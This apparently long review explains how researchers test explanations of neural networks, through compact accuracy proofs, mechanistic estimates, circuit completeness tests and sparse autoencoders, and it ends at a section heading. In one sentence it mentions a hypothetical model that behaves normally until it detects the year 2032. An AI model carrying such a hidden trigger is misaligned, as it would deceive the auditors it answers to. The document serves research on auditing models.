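An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. At 50 questions for each, a full reconstruction takes 100,000 questions, or about 12,000 if we find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range. A maze of 100 by 100 cells with the same 5 actions has 500 million possible transitions, but we can rule out nearly all of them if we know the agent can move only to neighbouring cells.

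A real environment has no agreed list of states. The procedure doesn't need the true probabilities, but the auditor has to phrase every question in terms of states and actions, so the procedure can't reveal a distinction the auditor hasn't thought of. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also excludes irreversible events, such as a crash or an explosion. The proof relies on repeated trials, and the agent can't go back and try again after such an event.

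It is also hard to know δ. Richens and colleagues hope their result will help people oversee agents that understand an environment better than their overseers do. But δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent, and in an unknown environment nobody knows how well that agent would do. We could let the robot carry out its bets and count its wins, but we would then be watching the door ourselves and could estimate *P* without the robot. The procedure is most useful when we have another reason to trust the agent's competence, such as a long record of success at related tasks, and that record would have to cover the transitions we are asking about.

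## Very small networks: explanations that account for the whole model

An agent's choices can reveal a model of its environment without showing how its network produces those choices. A complete explanation of a network should be easiest to find when its weights fit on a page or two, but even then it is hard to tell whether anything is missing.

Two lines of research use a network's accuracy to test an explanation of the network. One turns the explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the accuracy. The other uses the explanation to predict the accuracy, then compares the prediction with the accuracy measured by ordinary testing.

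### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They repeated the training 151 times, and the resulting networks got 99.92% of all possible sequences right on average.

These networks first divide their attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as one that is smaller by 1. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The networks then copy the numbers to their output in proportion to the attention each received, so the answer is 40. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

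Gross and colleagues tested how much this explanation accounts for by using it to prove lower bounds on the network's accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with an argument that, for any network of this design, the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If neither 12 nor 7 alone can stop the network from outputting 40, a mixture of the two can't either, so the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Even shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for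 them.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Quantities left open | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Groups of small numbers, with shared terms combined | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Groups of small numbers, with each term bounded separately | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

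The third column counts the free quantities needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold. Proofs that rely on more understanding of the network are shorter and leave fewer quantities free, but they prove less.

The last two rows differ only in how they handle sums. Suppose one term is roughly *y* and another roughly −*y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always near 0, but adding the smallest value of each gives −10. Combining the parts that depend on *y* before finding the minimum avoids this underestimate, and here it doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

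Even the shortest proofs leave at least 4,000 quantities open, about half the number of weights. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part that deals with copying, apparently because they knew that the network copies numbers but not how its weights do so. Trying to prove something with the two-step explanation exposed this gap, even though the explanation sounds complete.

### Why small errors add up

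A proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms could each shift that lead by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, the shifts typically add up to 0.1 or less, and the network is almost always right. But a proof without information about the signs has to allow for a total shift of 1, so it can't certify the answer.

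Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrix that determines attention. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an approximation that keeps only the main pattern is very accurate. However, the matrix is a product of several others. To save computation, the researchers approximated each of these separately instead of multiplying them, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens.

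With more layers the problem gets worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound for the error at each layer of a deep network:

error at this layer ≤ *K* × (error at the previous layer) + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10.

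That paper tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one list of features. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model. One reason is that the proof treats each unit as if a single feature determined its value, but the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately.

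Proofs have been more successful at comparing explanations of small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two research teams gave incompatible explanations of the same network, whose task was to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two successive rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes another explanation and turns both it and the earlier work into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. This is good evidence for it, although the result also depends on the skill of whoever writes each proof.

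Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a small circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a specified range, but does not attempt to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof and verification methods of this kind still work only on small models.

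### Predicting accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now pursues estimates instead of proofs. It treats an explanation of a network as a way to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it follows from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

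The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes *n*-bit inputs. A rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why.

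This strictness is useful for rare events. Suppose a failure requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, but observing the failure would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its first form, it says that for every network design there is an estimation procedure, and for every set of weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

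- The procedure takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because the "explanation" could state the answer. The revised version therefore splits the input into two parts, *c* and *x*. The procedure receives a random *c* and has to estimate the average output over all *x*. A short explanation can't list the answer for every *c*, so it has to contain something more general about the network. A further version requires that someone can find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

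The principle is not fully formal, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on a stronger conjecture in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling by a certain logarithmic factor. They found estimators that do so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which only requires matching sampling, remains open.

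### Counting surprises

Matching sampling is a test of efficiency. For full understanding, the organisation uses a stricter test called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A result with a one-in-two chance carries one bit of surprise, and a result with a one-in-2¹¹ chance carries 11 bits. The total is the surprise in the results that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

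Training can also be measured in bits of selection. For example, picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks is 40 bits of selection. An explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. If the surprise is greater, some of the network's success still looks like a coincidence.

This rules out explanations that only list the network's behaviour case by case. Such a list may predict the accuracy perfectly, but each case that happens to come out right adds to the total.

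### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The organisation has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small internal state with the same weights at each step. They replace any negative value in that state with zero, an operation called ReLU.

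| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly |

With two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. A hand-built version of the 10-parameter network shows how the design can find it. After the first number, the network's two internal values are ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀). After the second, they are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, which equals *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the score for the second position is *x*₀ − *x*₁. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

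In the trained network, the difference between the two scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the correct coefficient is the larger, which is enough to make the answer right. The line where the two numbers are equal runs through the other two regions, so the coefficients there need to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹. The small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly, and the network gets the pairs between that line and the true one wrong. These make up about one in 2π × 2¹¹ pairs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

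A few operations thus gave a result that would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The surprises add up to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the close agreement in the remaining two

The organisation thinks training plausibly supplied about that much selection, and concludes that it fully understands the network. It did not measure how much selection training supplied, so even for a network with only ten parameters, this conclusion is partly a judgement.

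Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of the network's accuracy is about as efficient as sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand the network. They learned enough to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

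Researchers identified what five of the 16 internal units in the 432-parameter network approximately compute. One tracks the largest number before the latest one. Another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three each take a maximum and subtract the latest number from it. Two of these three leave one particular earlier number out of the maximum.

Such leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task. For the numbers 3, 9, 5 and 7, the maximum stays 9 unless 9 is left out, which gives 7, the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have many connections and don't correspond to anything in the hand-built one. The approximations also get worse for more complicated units, and nobody has worked out how much they affect the result.

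This is a substantial finding by the usual standards of interpretability research, since it describes what several units do and leads to a working algorithm. The organisation still calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Testing the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and each run takes only about 2,900 multiplications. The organisation has posed matching this as an open challenge and says success would be a major breakthrough. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, the organisation suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

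### Wide networks with random weights

Untrained networks are easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and applies ReLU. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

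The method passes a description of the input distribution through the network, instead of individual inputs. Each sum in the first layer follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation σ that depends on the weights. After ReLU, its average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. These averages can be used to calculate the averages of the sums in the second layer exactly. However, the second-layer sums are not exactly normal, so their averages after the next ReLU have to be approximated.

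Wu and colleagues make their estimate by tracking cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates them layer by layer, up to a chosen order *K*. In a wide random network, each sum combines many small and nearly independent terms, so the departures are small, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the width *n* grows.

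For a fixed number of layers and a small enough tolerance ε, the best version takes time proportional to *n*/ε², whereas sampling takes *n*²/ε². With 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

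The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that the last unit exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero, but their method had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower. Hilton (2025) discusses this kind of problem in *Low probability estimation*, with the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

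Three cases remain open:

- **Deep networks.** Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error depends on (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. If the network is as deep as it is wide, this doesn't shrink as *K* increases.
- **Narrow networks.** The departures from a normal distribution are larger, and tracking higher-order cumulants can make the estimate worse.
- **Trained networks.** Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method discards those. The estimator would need additional information about which ones to keep.

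The 432-parameter network combines these difficulties. It has only 16 internal units, and training has shaped its weights. It reuses those weights at all ten steps, which allows more structure to arise than independent random weights would.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited others to improve the estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. The contest, run with AIcrowd, offered $100,000 in prizes and allowed any method, including sampling. Trained networks are a harder problem, and the organisation proposes starting from the random network and updating the explanation at each step of training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the organisation's researchers writes that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

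### Does a good prediction make an explanation complete?

Predicting accuracy is a demanding test because it covers every part of the network that affects accuracy. A researcher can't pass it by describing only the five clearest units. It also lets researchers compare explanations directly, which is hard to do with tests that remove one part of a network at a time, including the usual tests of circuits.

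But matching sampling is not enough for completeness. The organisation considers full understanding a harder goal, and the explanation of the 32-parameter network may match sampling without achieving it. If a network behaves differently on one input in a million, this changes its accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the error of 10,000 samples. An explanation could therefore predict accuracy to within that error and still leave out the rare behaviour. An auditor who cares about such behaviour would have to estimate its probability directly.

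The error rate also depends on the choice of inputs. The figure of one in 13,000 applies to pairs of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the same network would make many more mistakes if most pairs were almost equal. In this simple case, the explanation predicts those mistakes too because it describes the dividing line, whereas an estimate of average accuracy would not predict them.

A more basic objection is that the explanation may be useless to a human reader. The organisation accepts this, and expects explanations of large networks to be perhaps as long as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, with an algorithm reading them instead. It calls its approach "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Researchers disagree about whether full reverse-engineering is a sensible goal for large models.

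The objection is weaker if the auditor has a precise question. If they want to know how often a model's output meets a stated condition, a reliable number is more useful than a readable but partial account. But somebody has to define the condition first. An unreadable explanation could help the auditor estimate how often a model writes code with a particular flaw without revealing another ability they never thought to ask about, which a readable explanation might show.

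Readability also affects trust. A compact proof can be certain even if no person can follow it, because a computer can check it. A mechanistic estimate gives no such guarantee, because it relies on assumptions, such as independence, that may fail for a particular network. Researchers can compare estimates with sampling for common events, but not for events too rare to sample, where the estimates would be most valuable.

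The weights alone may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. The organisation therefore plans to follow the network through training and record structure as it forms. An auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

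## One sentence pattern in GPT-2: testing whether a circuit is complete

Nobody can yet explain a language model well enough to calculate its accuracy from its weights. Researchers usually propose a circuit for one narrow behaviour and test it by removing parts of the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They used sentences of one pattern, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Much of the later work on circuits uses the same task.

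### How the circuit works

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current one, and its "attention" to a word is the share it takes from there. The proposed circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, which work in three steps:

- At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Others get the same information indirectly, through the word after the first "John".
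- At the final "to", four heads read this record and steer later heads' attention away from "John".
- Three "name movers" therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two "negative name movers" lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced the signal from one attention head to a chosen destination with the signal it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If this made the right answer much less likely, the connection mattered.

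### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives every possible next word a score. Let *F* be the score of the right name minus that of the wrong name, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model *M*, *F* is 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps general information about the grammar but removes information about which name is repeated.

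A circuit *C* is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model *M* when everything outside the circuit is removed. The circuit's score, *F*(*C*), was 0.46 lower than the whole model's score, *F*(*M*), so the circuit kept 87% of the score.

Minimality requires that every part of the circuit matters. Removing one part may have no effect if another does the same job, so the test lets the researcher remove a set of other parts first. For every part, Wang and colleagues found a set such that, once it was gone, removing the part changed the score by at least 1% of its original value.

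A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike when they lose the same parts. For *every* set *K* of parts of the circuit, this difference should be small:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If the model has a second mechanism that the circuit leaves out, removing the first mechanism will stop the circuit from working, but the model will still work.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets to check, so researchers can only sample them. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the differences were small and the circuit seemed complete. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to increase the difference. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete,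 although the earlier tests did not reveal it.

Faithfulness alone can favour a less complete circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the negative name movers and some other heads, and its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's. They easily showed that it was incomplete by removing heads at random, though the targeted search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

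These tests cover only attention heads. GPT-2 also has an MLP in each layer, which Wang and colleagues left in place throughout. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed, so even a perfect score would have shown only that no important attention heads were missing.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Only four had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The researchers suggest that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part.

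Backup parts are easy to miss in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the known parts first and then looks for parts whose influence has grown. Adding those parts improved the circuits for another task in several model families. In five of eight models, adding them worked better than adding the next heads of the same type.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits for telling living from non-living things in four models, then searched for backups and found almost no sign of a compact one. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many parts.

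The results also depend on what replaces the removed parts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that with one choice of replacement, the proposed heads looked no better than a random set of the same size or no heads. With replacements taken from similar prompts, keeping only the proposed heads reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 0.28 on one task, compared with 0.65 for keeping a random set and 0.69 for keeping none.

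### A simpler definition

Recent work often tests completeness with a single removal: it removes the whole circuit and measures how much of the performance remains. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use two ratios:

faithfulness = *P*(circuit alone) / *P*(whole model)

remaining performance = *P*(model without the circuit) / *P*(whole model)

Here *P* is the probability of the expected next word. The ideal values are 1 and 0.

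They applied these to a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. In each layer's MLP, only 8 of 8,192 units can be active at a time, which makes individual units easier to interpret. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 units has a faithfulness of 0.95, and without it the remaining performance is 0.2. Some units respond to particular words such as "something", one responds to a character's hunger, and others raise the probability of "eat".

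The circuit alone gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93, and the model without the circuit still gives it about 0.2, so something outside the circuit also supports the answer. The circuit explains only this one prompt. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 15 other prompts, and 14 of these searches reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 units. The median size was 12 units.

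The single removal corresponds to one of the many comparisons in Wang and colleagues' test, the one in which *K* is the whole circuit. A small network shows what it can miss. Part D detects a signal and passes it to parts A and B, and the output switches on if either A or B is on. A removed part always stays off. Suppose a researcher finds D and A but misses B:

| What the researcher runs | Working parts | Does the signal reach the output? |
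|---|---|---|
| Whole network | D, A, B | yes |
| Proposed circuit alone | D, A | yes |
| Network without the circuit | B | no |
| Circuit without A | D | no |
| Network without A | D, B | yes |

The circuit scores perfectly in the second and third rows, with a faithfulness of 1 and a remaining performance of 0. B still works, but it no longer receives a signal from D. The last two rows show that the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because without A the network still works and the circuit doesn't. The backup name movers in GPT-2 are in a similar position to B, since they too depend on earlier heads to identify the repeated name.

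### Different circuits for the same behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits made of connections between parts. After finding one for the sentence task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each chooses the right name every time when everything else is set to zero. Removing either one reduces the rest of the model to about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

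Both circuits therefore pass the simpler completeness test, although each leaves out nearly all of the other. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both, like D above, or other parts of the model interfere when one circuit is missing. Twenty searches with the penalty gave circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active side by side in normal operation, unlike backups that take over after damage. Their tests don't establish this, because a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may do little in the intact model. For example, their smallest circuit has three connections and one attention head, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But that head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which work against the right answer in the intact model.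 *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes it as a copy-suppression head, so on its own it may do the task by suppressing the repeated name more than the other name.

Stricter requirements make the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method that replaces removed parts with more realistic values. The lowest overlap between any two of its circuits was 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words.

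Researchers can count the alternatives in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that do this perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations.

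They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. A match had to pass an interchange test, in which they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly. In one network for which Méloux and colleagues list the matches, two formulas use the same two units and differ only in whether each unit's signal stands for a condition or its opposite. Others differ in substance, such as in which of two units the algorithm uses. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

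### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the task because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem with neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism.

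The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network. If *r* of *B* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is (1 + *r*)/(*B* + 1), which estimates how often a random network would do so. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper reports three experiments with probes:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing at whether a film review was positive, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
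- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations.** The researchers tried to read the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its vectors for the words in place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation, before any further processing. After random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly.

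The trained networks may still contain the information despite these results. A random network still passes on which words it received, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review. The comparison measures what training added, like the comparison with an untrained Othello-GPT. It also can't be used to choose between two circuits that both do much better than random networks.

### Treating explanations as estimates

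*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them and the uncertainty instead of choosing one.

Better tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit. In the network with D, A and B, normal runs are consistent with D and A, with D and B, or with all three. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because two are equally small and both leave something out. But if we force A on while D is off, the output switches on, which the explanation with only D and B fails to predict. Forcing B on rules out D and A in the same way, so only the full explanation is left. In a large network, however, nobody knows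 in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

Researchers can also make a claim that holds no matter how many circuits exist. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests claims such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". The researchers run the model on two prompts with different right answers and copy the outputs of a set of heads from the first run into the second. The test succeeds if the model switches to the first prompt's answer.

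They prove that establishing a claim with an error rate of at most α takes at least ln(1/α)/*D* trials on average, where *D* measures how much each trial helps distinguish the model from the most similar one for which the claim is false. Suppose we want to show, with α = 0.05, that one particular set succeeds more than 90% of the time. If its true success rate is 94%, we need at least about 290 trials on average, but if it is 91%, we need more than 5,000.

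Circuit studies that use only a few prompts can be wrong about borderline cases. When He and colleagues tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts, the results supported false claims near the threshold 38% of the time. With enough trials, they certified 220 of 223 claims about models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They also compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. The smallest set of heads they found for the same task had one head in one run and five in another, although the models' accuracies were 99% and 97%. A circuit found in one copy of a model may therefore not apply to a copy retrained from scratch.

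### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field lacks agreed rules for what each kind of evidence supports. For instance, an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, because the rest of the network also reacts to the change. They cite zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it.

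Hu and colleagues propose that researchers test each of these steps separately: whether they have chosen the right kind of unit, whether the network uses the information that a probe finds, what each part does, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same across models. At every step, they should check how much the result depends on how they measured it.

The last step is one way to deal with non-uniqueness, because the algorithm may be stable even when its parts differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva alter parts outside each model's circuit to create variants that should use the same algorithm, then check whether the variants' activations are more similar to those of their own original than to those of the other model.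 If they are about equally similar to both, the score is close to 1.

For two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, the average score on the sentence task was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method still needs a circuit to start from, and that circuit may be missing something important.

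Méloux and colleagues themselves raise a more practical possibility, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a model does. Wang and colleagues' circuit passes that test to some extent. Since it relies on finding the repeated name, they predicted that repeating the other name too would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the incomplete explanation did lead them to a correct and specific prediction. Korznikov and colleagues likewise made "eat" much less likely by reversing and amplifying the signal of the unit for hunger.

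I find this answer convincing when the aim is to change a behaviour and one can check that the change worked.

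## Feature lists for large language models: how much they leave out

A circuit covers only one behaviour. An auditor looking for abilities that nobody has thought to test would need something broader, such as a list of every feature in the model. If each entry had a reliable description, the auditor could search the list for, say, knowledge of nerve agents, and finding nothing would show that the model has none.

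Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that people struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the models' internal mechanisms. In 2023 Anthropic announced a method for finding features in small language models. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), Anthropic called features better units of analysis than individual neurons and presented them as a way to break complex networks into parts that people can understand.

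### Superposition

Many neurons, the individual units in a model's MLPs, seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory, including the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension.

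Suppose a network has to record how French a text is, *f*₁, and how much it concerns dogs, *f*₂, but has only one number *h* for both. It can store *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Later computation can then recover *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*), which is correct unless both features are active. If each is independently active on 1% of texts, both are active on only one text in 10,000. On a French text about dogs, the two values may cancel, and *h* is then 0, as it is for an English text about taxes.

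A linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the two features are. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions need to overlap only slightly, but a reading along one direction still picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations *x* at one layer, computes a strength for every feature on its list, and rebuilds the activations from the few features with nonzero strengths. With slightly simpler symbols, this is the form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use:

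*z* = σ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *z* contains the strengths and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Each row of *E* produces the reading for one feature, and each column of *D* is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most readings to zero, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² small, and many designs add a penalty for using many features.

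In a small example, activations have two dimensions and the list has three features, A, B and C. Both *b* and *c* are zero, *E* uses the same directions as *D*, and only the largest reading is kept.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when A has strength 2 | Reading when A has strength 2 and B has strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | −1.5 |

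In the first case, the activations are (2, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. In the second case, they are (1.5, 0.87). The autoencoder keeps A at 1.5 and rebuilds (1.5, 0), which loses 25% of the squared length. Feature B is on the list and active, but its reading is 0 because A's overlap with it cancels the signal. A slower search through combinations of features would have found the correct one.

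Real lists have thousands to millions of features. People or other language models write a short description of each feature after reading the texts on which it is strongest.

### Three measures of what is missing

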